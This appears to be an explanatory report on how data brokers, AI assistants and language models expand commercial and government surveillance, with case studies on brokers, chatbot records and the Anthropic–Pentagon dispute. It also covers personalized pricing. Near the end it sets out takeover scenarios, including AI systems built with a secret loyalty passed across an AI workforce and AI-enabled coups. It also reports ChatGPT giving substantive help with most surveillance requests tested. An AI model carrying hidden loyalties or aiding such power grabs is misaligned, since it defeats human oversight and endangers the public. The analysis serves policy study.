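Agencies can buy more than location data. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* lists insurance claims, medical bills and airline passenger records, which resemble the bookings at issue in the EU court's Opinion 1/15. Nobody outside the agencies knows the full extent of what they buy, and for years the agencies did not know either. EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* recounts that a group of senior advisers found the intelligence agencies could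 not say how much data they bought or what they did with it. The intelligence agencies published their first statistics on these purchases in September 2026. Federal law enforcement has published nothing comparable, and Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require it to.

### The bills that would close the gap

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location data and certain other records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. A new version is part of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which members of both parties introduced in March 2026. Agencies could still get the data with a warrant or another suitable court process.

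Supporters hoped to attach these limits to the renewal of Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without a separate court order for each target. Congress could not agree, and the law lapsed on June 12. Collection continues under existing court approvals until March 17, 2027, which reduces the pressure on lawmakers to reach a deal.

In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan was reportedly to add the renewal to the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them. If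 the renewal passes without limits on government purchases of personal data, supporters of those limits will lose their best chance to force a vote.

### One request to every broker

California has tried to give people a way to remove their data from the trade. Before 2026, a resident had to find each broker and write to it separately. If someone wrote to 500 brokers and a third of them failed to fulfill the request, that person would have about 167 requests left to pursue, without knowing whether those brokers held any of their data.

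Under California's Delete Act, a resident can send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through an online platform called DROP. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days and delete matching records. The first 45-day period ended only in mid-September, so the system has a short track record.

Even if every broker complies, some data will remain. A broker can delete only what it can match to the request. The record from the parking lot contains an advertising ID but no name, so the woman would have to find that ID in her phone's settings and add it to her request. The law also exempts some data, including certain public records, and it doesn't cover what the weather app itself keeps or a copy already in a police file.

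Brokers must also register with the state each year and disclose what kinds of data they collect. They must report whether they sold or shared data in the past year with the federal government, law enforcement, foreign actors such as China, or developers of generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images). CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) describes a hypothetical broker that collects locations through phone apps and sells information to a startup building a chatbot. That broker might have to report selling data to a generative AI developer.

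The answers are only a rough guide. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator, has observed brokers giving incorrect information. Even a truthful yes leaves out what matters most to the people in the data, such as whether the developer trained a model on it or added it to particular users' profiles. Adding it to profiles would give an assistant facts that those users had never told it.

The fine for failing to register properly is $200 a day. National Public Data, a broker whose 2024 breach exposed hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers, registered 230 days late, and the regulator sought $46,000. In January 2026 the regulator fined Datamasters $45,000 for selling data, including lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, without registering. Brokers could treat such fines as an ordinary business cost. The penalty for ignoring deletion requests could be much larger, because the $200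 applies to each request for each day. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million.

### Advertising in assistants

AI companies could in principle sell conversations as brokers sell locations. The large ones promise not to, but some use conversations to choose advertisements.

| Assistant | Role of conversations in advertising | Company's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Help choose ads and posts in most countries since December 2025 | Meta does not sell personal information |
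| Muse | None, according to Meta | Conversations stay separate from its ad systems |
| ChatGPT, free and Go plans | Help choose ads, under the terms of the US test that began in February 2026 | OpenAI does not sell data or show conversations to advertisers |
| Claude | None; Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would stay free of ads | Anthropic does not sell users' data |

When Meta announced its policy in October 2025, it gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. The policy did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

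OpenAI matches ads to the subject of the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, to past chats. It labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and says they don't influence those answers. At launch it showed no ads to users under 18 or in conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

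Under this arrangement, a company sells access to a person's attention and keeps the data, but some information can still leak when the person clicks on an ad. Suppose a lender pays for an ad that appears in conversations about borrowing from relatives, and the man who quarreled with his sister over the loan clicks on it. The lender can tell which ad brought him to its website. When he enters his name in the application form, the lender can record that he has probably been discussing a family debt, even though OpenAI has not sold or disclosed his conversation.

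### Why assistants differ from brokers

The data broker trade is a poor guide to what large AI companies are likely to do deliberately with their records. Users know which company runs their assistant, can usually delete conversations and can leave, whereas people can't boycott a broker they have never heard of. An assistant company also has commercial reasons not to sell its notes on users. A competitor could use them to offer the same personal service, and news of the sale might drive subscribers away.

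But a direct relationship with customers has not always stopped companies from selling their data. AT&T and Verizon had paying customers to lose and still sold access to those customers' locations. The customers could not see the sales, so they had no reason to leave. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favor of the Federal Communications Commission's effort to fine the two companies.

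Personal data can also be sold when a company fails. The genetic testing company 23andMe had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in 2025, and their data was put up for sale. A nonprofit led by one of 23andMe's founders bought the data and promised to keep the existing privacy policy. If an insurer had made the highest bid, customers would have had to rely on courts and state regulators to hold the insurer to that policy. If a small companion-app company ran out of money, its records of users' private conversations could be sold in the same way.

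Other software can copy people's conversations with an AI assistant without the assistant company's involvement. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that a group of browser extensions with more than eight million users had copied conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. One of them, Urban VPN, presented itself as a privacy tool, but its privacy policy allowed the publisher to share browsing data with an affiliated data broker.

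Agents create another route to data brokers, because they have to give information to other businesses to get things done. To arrange the family dinner, an agent might tell a restaurant about a guest's allergy, a delivery service about an address and a taxi company about an elderly mother's wheelchair. Each business can keep what it receives and, where the law allows, sell it. The guests' details could reach a broker through the restaurant even if the company that runs the agent kept every promise about its own records.

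## How does AI change what governments can do with personal data?

A government agency could buy the dinner guests' details from that broker, but it would then have to find something useful in them and in the billions of other records it had bought. For most of the history of surveillance, a shortage of people to do this work limited what governments could learn. During the Vietnam War, as Just Security recounts, the US Army ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and antiwar activists. At that rate of about 67 files per agent, keeping files on ten million people would have taken 150,000 agents.

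Computers made it much cheaper to collect data but not to understand it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes a program code-named SOMALGET, under which the US National Security Agency (NSA) recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Most callers still had some privacy because nobody had time to listen to all their calls. If each of the country's roughly 400,000 residents made five minutes of calls a day, the agency would have needed more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts to hear them all.

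### From matching to reading

Older software mostly linked records that shared an identifier. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, used FALCON-SA, a tool from the company Palantir, to connect government and commercial databases through details such as names and phone numbers. Someone first had to sort the information into categories, and the software could do little with the text of a letter or a chat.

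A language model can read the text of people's messages, so an analyst can ask an open question, such as who in a city is likely to organize a protest next month. The answer might include a woman who texted "bring the banners to my garage at six", even though she never used the word "protest" and nobody had searched for her name. It could also help find a kidnapper or a foreign spy by searching millions of messages in languages that few analysts read.

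US rules for intelligence data are mostly designed for searches by people. To find an American's messages in data collected on foreigners, an analyst normally types in a name or email address, which leaves a record for auditors. A model can find the messages from a description instead. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and readers must ask for the name, but a model may be able to work it out from the other details. Agencies are also supposed to delete most unreviewed data about Americans after five years, unless a senior official confirms in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could write 20,000 of these justifications a day, far more than the 20 or so an official could read with some care.

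These arguments from Just Security are about what could happen. The writer works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, and agencies keep most of their use of language models on this data secret. An agency could also make a model log every document it opens, which would leave a fuller record than most human searches do. But the FBI repeatedly broke the search rules even when people ran all the searches themselves, including by looking up political donors and people arrested during protests.

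### A hundred organizers among a million people

Suppose an agency has messages from 1,000,000 people and wants to find the 100 who organize protests. Its tool finds 90% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

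Only 90 of the 10,089 people the tool flags are organizers, a precision of 0.9%. Non-organizers outnumber organizers so heavily that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces about 10,000 false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one non-organizer in 11,000.

A tool that flags 10,089 out of 1,000,000 people as possible protest organizers removes almost 99% of the work of finding them, even though most of the people it flags are not organizers. If five minutes with a person's messages is enough to tell whether they organize protests, checking all 1,000,000 people would take one employee about 40 years. Checking only the 10,089 would take 21 employees a week, and they would find 90 of the 100 organizers.

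The agency might also skip the checks, because adding someone to a watchlist or questioning them at the border takes it very little effort, and an official may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. It would then treat 9,999 people who organized nothing as suspects, and most would never learn why. If the government wants to discourage protest, frightening the wrong people may work nearly as well as frightening the organizers, because their friends will hear about it.

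The 1% error rate is also hard to measure when a tool predicts what people will do. If the police visit a man because the tool flagged him as a future organizer, and he then organizes nothing, nobody can tell whether the tool was wrong or the visit deterred him.

### Anthropic's two limits

In early 2026, a dispute became public between the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over whether the military could use AI this way on Americans. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*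 (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

In fall 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language added to all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate that AI could combine the scattered records agencies already buy into a picture of anyone's life.

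On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

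Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic under two laws in early March, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

The courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. She also pointed out that a day after the formal designation, a senior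 defense official was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. In April, the same court had said that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

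Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of military contracts. Neither court decided whether the department may use AI to analyze bulk data about Americans.

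### The argument that the law is enough

The Pentagon says it never needed Anthropic's limit on surveillance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". If he is right, the limit would mainly give a private company a say in how the military follows the law.

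Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over how the military lawfully uses a tool it depends on. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The department also claims that Anthropic once proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which would work poorly in an emergency.

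According to Just Security, the department does not count the records it buys from data brokers as mass surveillance. The government also does not count Americans' messages that it picks up while targeting foreigners. Under these definitions, an agency could search a million Americans' purchased records for protest organizers and deny that it was conducting mass surveillance. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic about how much data the department collects and what AI could do with it.

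Officials have also considered some very large programs legal, including the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which lasted about a decade before Congress stopped it. Government policy can change faster than law. In June 2026, the Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's rules for AI in national security. Its new memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how.

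### What OpenAI signed

On February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions Anthropic wanted and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI considers its version easier to enforce because its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software it controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved. That is an advantage over Anthropic's terms, which Anthropic could not enforce technically. But OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected.

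After widespread criticism (The Intercept, 2026), OpenAI and the Department of Defense added more specific terms to their deal on March 2. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) welcomes some of these terms but finds gaps in each.

| Term | Objection |
|---|---|
| The department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans | Agencies describe the Americans in bulk data as incidental, so they could call the surveillance unintentional |
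| The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased data | The government has long argued that only collecting data is surveillance, and that searching data it already holds is not |
| Use must comply with the Fourth Amendment and other listed laws | The government has never published its legal reasoning on data purchases, and no court has reviewed it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement | Another military unit could run a search for them, and OpenAI could sign a new agreement later |

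Laperruque illustrates the first gap with a Muslim prayer app whose location data the military reportedly bought. If 1% of the app's 98 million users were American, the purchase would have included data on nearly a million Americans, even if nobody had set out to track them.

OpenAI staff interpret the agreement more strictly. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, as saying that the agreement does not permit analysis of Americans' data bought in bulk from brokers. The March 2 terms support this reading, because they mention the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. If the department agrees with Barak, OpenAI's limit may be about as strict as Anthropic's. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract and the work is classified.

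In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use": OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection. Anthropic's refusal did not keep the military from getting advanced AI, whatever the courts decide about the company.

### Systems already in use

China has the best-documented system for flagging suspects across a whole population. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from identity records, checkpoints and other sources in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that police used with it and found that officers had instructions to investigate people for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their neighbors.

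According to a leaked bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges. It is very unlikely that so many people had planned violence, so the platform did harm even when it was wrong. It did this before modern language models existed.

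In the US, ICE uses language models for narrower tasks. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, lists a Palantir tool that has summarized and translated tips from the public since May 2025. That same month, the news site 404 Media described ELITE, another Palantir tool, which shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which runs Medicaid, so people may have provided them to get medical care. If a score of 60 out of 100 means a 60% chance that the address is current, officers who act on such scores will go to the wrong home four times in ten.

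As described, these ICE tools help the agency handle leads and find particular people, rather than answer open questions about what a population believes.

### Plans, and help from a chatbot

Other projects have not been shown to work, or even to exist. In October 2025, *Wired* reported that ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to search social media around the clock for people to deport, and wanted bidders to explain how they would use AI. The same month, OpenAI described a user, probably linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records.

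A government without skilled engineers might turn to a public chatbot for help with surveillance or censorship. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) made 55 direct requests in plain language, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%). The requests included a facial recognition system for 500 cameras and a product that would covertly predict which employees were likely to file complaints. ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship. It mentioned legal or ethical concerns in 24 of its 55 replies.

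The 60% applies only to the requests tested, which were not a representative sample, so it does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The study covered only the free public version of ChatGPT between March 2 and May 17, 2026, and OpenAI did not disclose which model it used. The researchers ran each request once, and one person judged the replies. The scoring was yes or no, so a vague outline counted the same as a working program if both were substantive. Some requests also had ordinary uses, such as one for a system that detects when truck drivers are tired.

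The study also did not compare ChatGPT with a web search. Hussain concedes that much of the information is probably available elsewhere, scattered across other sources, and that a skilled surveillance engineer would not need the help. A small police force might benefit more from a chatbot that combines the pieces and answers follow-up questions.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for protests. People using the same accounts also wrote sales material in which they promised to send the results to Chinese authorities. This shows that someone was developing and marketing the tool, but not that the authorities used it.

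### When courts can reach an assistant's records

If governments can demand the records of people's conversations with an AI assistant, they can read what people told it instead of inferring it. In the US, police generally need a warrant to get the content of someone's messages from an online service. A subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval, is enough for basic account details such as a name or payment method. OpenAI's published policy requires a warrant for the content of conversations. US law also lets online services disclose information voluntarily if they believe someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

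The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* probably strengthens the argument for requiring a warrant for chatbot conversations, since months of them can reveal far more than two hours of location data. But *Chatrie* did not involve chatbots, and a warrant requires only probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime.

In October 2025, *Forbes* reported the first publicly known warrant for a person's ChatGPT prompts. An undercover federal agent had been chatting with the suspected administrator of several child abuse websites, who mentioned some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Investigators then got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed those prompts and hand over the person's other conversations. They turned out not to need the data, because the suspect had told the agent enough to be identified.

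People suing an AI company can get records too, even of users who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The order applied to most consumer accounts, and OpenAI had to keep new conversations until late September. Wang later ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names often isn't enough to hide who wrote a text, but the lawyers must keep the conversations confidential.

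Judges have also disagreed about whether the other side in a case can see material that people create with AI assistants to prepare for court. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, had created with Claude and that agents had found on his devices. Heppner had written about his defense and later shared the documents with his lawyers, but Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to the authorities. The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over material from her use of ChatGPT, because the law protects what people prepare for their own lawsuits.

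A personal agent's records would contain information about other people as well as its user's questions. If the woman who planned the family dinner came under investigation, a warrant for her account could give the police her assistant's notes on her seven relatives, including the brothers' quarrel and the loan. The police would not normally have to tell the relatives that they had obtained the notes.

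## Could detailed models of people concentrate power?

The seven relatives could not contest the police's notes because they didn't know the police had them. That kind of imbalance increases informational power, the advantage of knowing more about people than they know about you. This power also depends on having something the other person needs or fears. A landlord with an empty apartment who learns that a woman must move out of her home by Friday can ask her for a higher rent, but a neighbor gains nothing from knowing it.

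Detailed user models could give their holders an advantage over the people modeled in many dealings at once. A seller could charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Employers, lenders and insurers could turn away people they expect to cost them money. A company or government could find the people likely to organize against it and stop them early, or threaten to reveal their secrets. The company that runs an assistant could treat its users worse once leaving would mean starting again with an assistant that knows nothing about them.

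### Three buyers and one seller

Ann, Ben and Carla each want one copy of a good that costs nothing to make. It is worth 10 to Ann, 8 to Ben and 5 to Carla, and each will buy it at any price up to that value.

| How the seller sets prices | Ann pays | Ben pays | Carla pays | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 10 | 10 | – | – | 10 | 0 |
| One price of 8 | 8 | 8 | – | 16 | 2 |
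| One price of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Perfect knowledge of each buyer | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 0 |
| Guesses that are off by 1 (average) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 3 |

A seller who can't tell the buyers apart earns the most by charging everyone 8. Ann pays 8 for something worth 10 to her, so she gains 2, and Carla doesn't buy. A seller who knows exactly what the good is worth to each buyer can charge each of them that amount and earn 7 more, 5 from Carla and 2 from Ann. Carla now gets the good, but she is no better off because she pays all it is worth to her.

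The last row assumes that the seller's guess about each buyer is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The seller charges 1 less than each guess to avoid losing sales. The buyers then keep 3 on average, more than at the single price of 8, although Ann does worse. Gonzaga (2018) examined personalized prices in a background paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* similarly concludes that these prices can help buyers like Carla whom sellers would otherwise ignore, but sometimes leave consumers worse off overall.

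Competition would help Ann more than the seller's errors do. If another shop sells the same good, each shop has to undercut the other, however much it knows about her, so knowing what people will pay is most valuable to a seller without competitors.

### What official studies have found

Regulators have found little personalized pricing of this kind. For the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018), test shoppers in eight countries visited 160 websites that sold televisions, shoes, hotel rooms or airline tickets. They compared what they saw with and without the site being able to observe details such as their past browsing or how they had reached it. Prices for identical products differed in only 6% of cases, typically by less than 1.6%, and were not consistently higher or lower. A note published by the OECD (2018)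 lists official British and French studies that found no evidence of personalized prices. It also describes an experiment in which 66 invented customers checked the prices of 25 airlines twice a day for three weeks, which found no evidence either.

These tests are old, and personalized pricing is hard to detect, according to the European study. The websites also had much less information about the shoppers than an assistant has about its user. A travel site might have a record of someone searching for the same flight twice, whereas an assistant with access to email could find messages showing that the person is flying to their father's funeral.

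Personalized ranking was much more common than personalized pricing. Of the 160 websites, 61% changed which offers they showed or in what order. A shop that puts the expensive version first can earn more from a customer without changing any price. FTC (2025), a staff summary of documents from companies that sell pricing tools, gives the hypothetical example of a shop that shows costlier baby thermometers to someone it takes for a new parent. In another example, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a discount because they will probably buy anyway.

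The vendors had at least 250 clients between them, and several said their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%, far below the 44% that perfect knowledge adds in the example with Ann, Ben and Carla. Even these figures may overstate the value of knowing individuals, because vendors have a reason to exaggerate and some of the tools set prices for whole stores.

Ferguson (2025), an FTC commissioner at the time, objected in his *Dissenting Statement* that the agency had rushed out the summary after only a couple of months of collecting documents. He now chairs the FTC, which opened a new inquiry in October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that the agency ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target to explain how they use personal data to set prices. The agency now says it "learned nothing about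 actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study, which had questioned only middlemen. The companies had 45 days to reply, so their answers were not due until mid-December.

The new inquiry also covers gig workers' pay, which companies could lower using the same advantage. A delivery company that knows which offers a driver has accepted could work out the lowest pay that driver will take. A driver who once accepted $6 for a long trip because the rent was due might keep getting offers of $6.

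### Rejection, blackmail and the cost of leaving

Someone whom an employer or insurer quietly screens out may never learn that they missed an offer, whereas a customer can see a high price. If ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten reject the same person is about one in ten million. If all ten instead rely on the same score from one company, with the same error rate, that chance is 20%. The company that makes the score could then keep people out of a whole line of work, even though none of the employers has much power alone.

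Blackmail requires only one damaging fact. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms, sent him a recording and an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. King carried on. As his case shows, a target may refuse to give in, and the blackmailer can no longer threaten to reveal a secret once it is out. But an organization with secrets about thousands of people can still coerce others when some refuse. Legislators might also go easy on an agency without being threatened, if they believe it has a file on them.

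An assistant's memory gives its company a milder hold over users. Suppose a man has used an assistant for two years. It costs $20 a month and is worth $40 a month to him. A rival at the same price would be worth only $30 a month for the first six months, while it learned about him, and $40 after that. Switching would cost him $60 in worse service. His current company could charge him up to $5 more a month for a year, or make the service worse by the same amount, before he would gain by leaving.

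The rival could make switching easier by importing his history. People in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion brought a summary of their preferences from their old assistant, and Muse users can export their files, so some memory is already portable. But a summary is less useful than the full record, and if he moves the full record, both companies will have it unless he deletes the original.

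### The US Army's files on protesters

CONUS Intel, named for the continental United States, was a Vietnam-era Army program with about 1,500 agents and files on at least 100,000 Americans. It monitored "virtually all political protest in the United States", according to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972). Agents infiltrated civilian groups and collected details of people's finances, psychiatric records and sex lives. According to a document on the CIA's website, the Army also took an interest in the Illinois politicians Adlai Stevenson III and Abner Mikva.

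The Army learned little from all this. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Sam Ervin, concluded that the files had no practical value to commanders who had to deal with riots, because most of the files described peaceful people exercising their rights. Almost every major Army unit in the US kept its own files, and nobody was in charge of them all. One regional headquarters had the equivalent of 100,000 file cards. When Senate staff asked about one of the main data banks in 1971, an Army computer specialist could not explain its codes.

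Former agents exposed the program in 1970, and the Army ordered the files destroyed. But in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by people the Army had watched, ruling five to four that they had not shown any specific harm.

Even a crude list can harm the people on it. The Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations' *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) recounts that the FBI gave the federal tax agency a list of more than 2,000 political groups and individuals, hoping that audits would "deal a blow to dissident elements". Between 1969 and 1973, a secret unit at the agency targeted more than 10,000 people and groups because of their politics, and it needed little more than their names and affiliations to do so.

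The committee's figures on mail also show how much a shortage of staff limited surveillance. Over 20 years in New York, the CIA screened more than 28 million letters and opened 214,820, fewer than one in 100. By one CIA estimate, the agency picked three quarters of the opened letters at random. A language model could read 28 million emails in full.

### East Germany's secret police

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants. Together, that was about one for every 60 people in a country of some 16 million. The Stasi left behind more than 100 kilometers of files.

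The Stasi used its knowledge to break up groups as well as to make arrests. In a practice it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition, officers spread rumors, sabotaged careers and made friends suspect one another, so that a group might fall apart without learning why. To do this, they needed to know about friendships and quarrels, the kind of information Muse's pages on contacts now record. Informants in churches and discussion circles helped keep the opposition small for decades.

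But the files did not keep the government in power in 1989. The Stasi had warned party leaders about growing discontent, but the economy was failing and the Soviet Union would not send troops to help. When about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on October 9, the security forces held back. A month later the Berlin Wall opened, and that winter citizens occupied Stasi offices to stop officers from destroying the records.

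### How a regime might become hard to replace

Some fear that AI could let a future regime rule without relying on security forces that might refuse orders. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), police, spies and soldiers limit their government because they can refuse particular orders and, if it treats them too badly, overthrow it or let others do so. If software did most of the surveillance and autonomous weapons did much of the fighting, a ruler would need fewer people willing to carry out orders.

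Using fewer people would also make a leak less likely. Suppose each of the Army's 1,500 agents had a 0.2% chance of going public in a given year, and each decided independently. The chance that at least one would go public that year would be 95%. With 15 agents running software that does the same work, the chance would be 3%.

The system could then find opponents before they organize. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put real pressure on the government. If protests, mutinies and leaks stopped working, people would have few ways left to remove their rulers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks, because humanity could not learn from the mistake and try again.

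Such a regime could begin with an elected leader or inside a company. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a self-coup, in which people already in office use an automated military to take powers they do not lawfully have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to its newest system and start using it for their own ends. In a report on AI-enabled coups quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty. A few compromised systems could then pass this loyalty on to an entire AI workforce.

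Knowledge about individuals is secondary in these scenarios. Plotters would want to know which officers might resist and which have debts or secrets, but they would gain more from AI that could do the officers' jobs. The full argument depends on several premises, each of which lacks important evidence.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software can replace most of the people who watch and analyze | Language models read and sort messages far more cheaply than people | A state that has cut its security staff this way and stayed in control |
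| Machines can replace the people who make arrests and fight | Militaries already use some autonomous weapons | A force that can hold a city without soldiers or police |
| The system finds opponents before they organize | China's platform in Xinjiang flagged thousands of people for detention | A test showing that such a system picks out future organizers, and that removing them stops a movement |
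| The ruler keeps control of the system | AI models usually follow their operator's instructions | A way to stop suppliers, engineers or rivals from turning the system against its owner |
| Nobody can reverse the outcome later | Some dictatorships have lasted for decades | A regime that has outlasted economic failure, succession fights and foreign pressure because of AI |

Control of the AI system may be an underrated weak point for a ruler who depends on it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that rulers have always needed and feared their own armed forces. AI would increase what the state can do but also make the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them. Many rulers guard against coups by dividing power among rival forces. A ruler who relied on one AI system for everything would lose that protection, and someone who took over the system might gain control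 of the state.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole chain, and that losing power becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to get it back. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so the likelihood of the danger is unknown. Surveillance could do great harm even without the later steps, as it did in East Germany.

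### Competition, errors and elections

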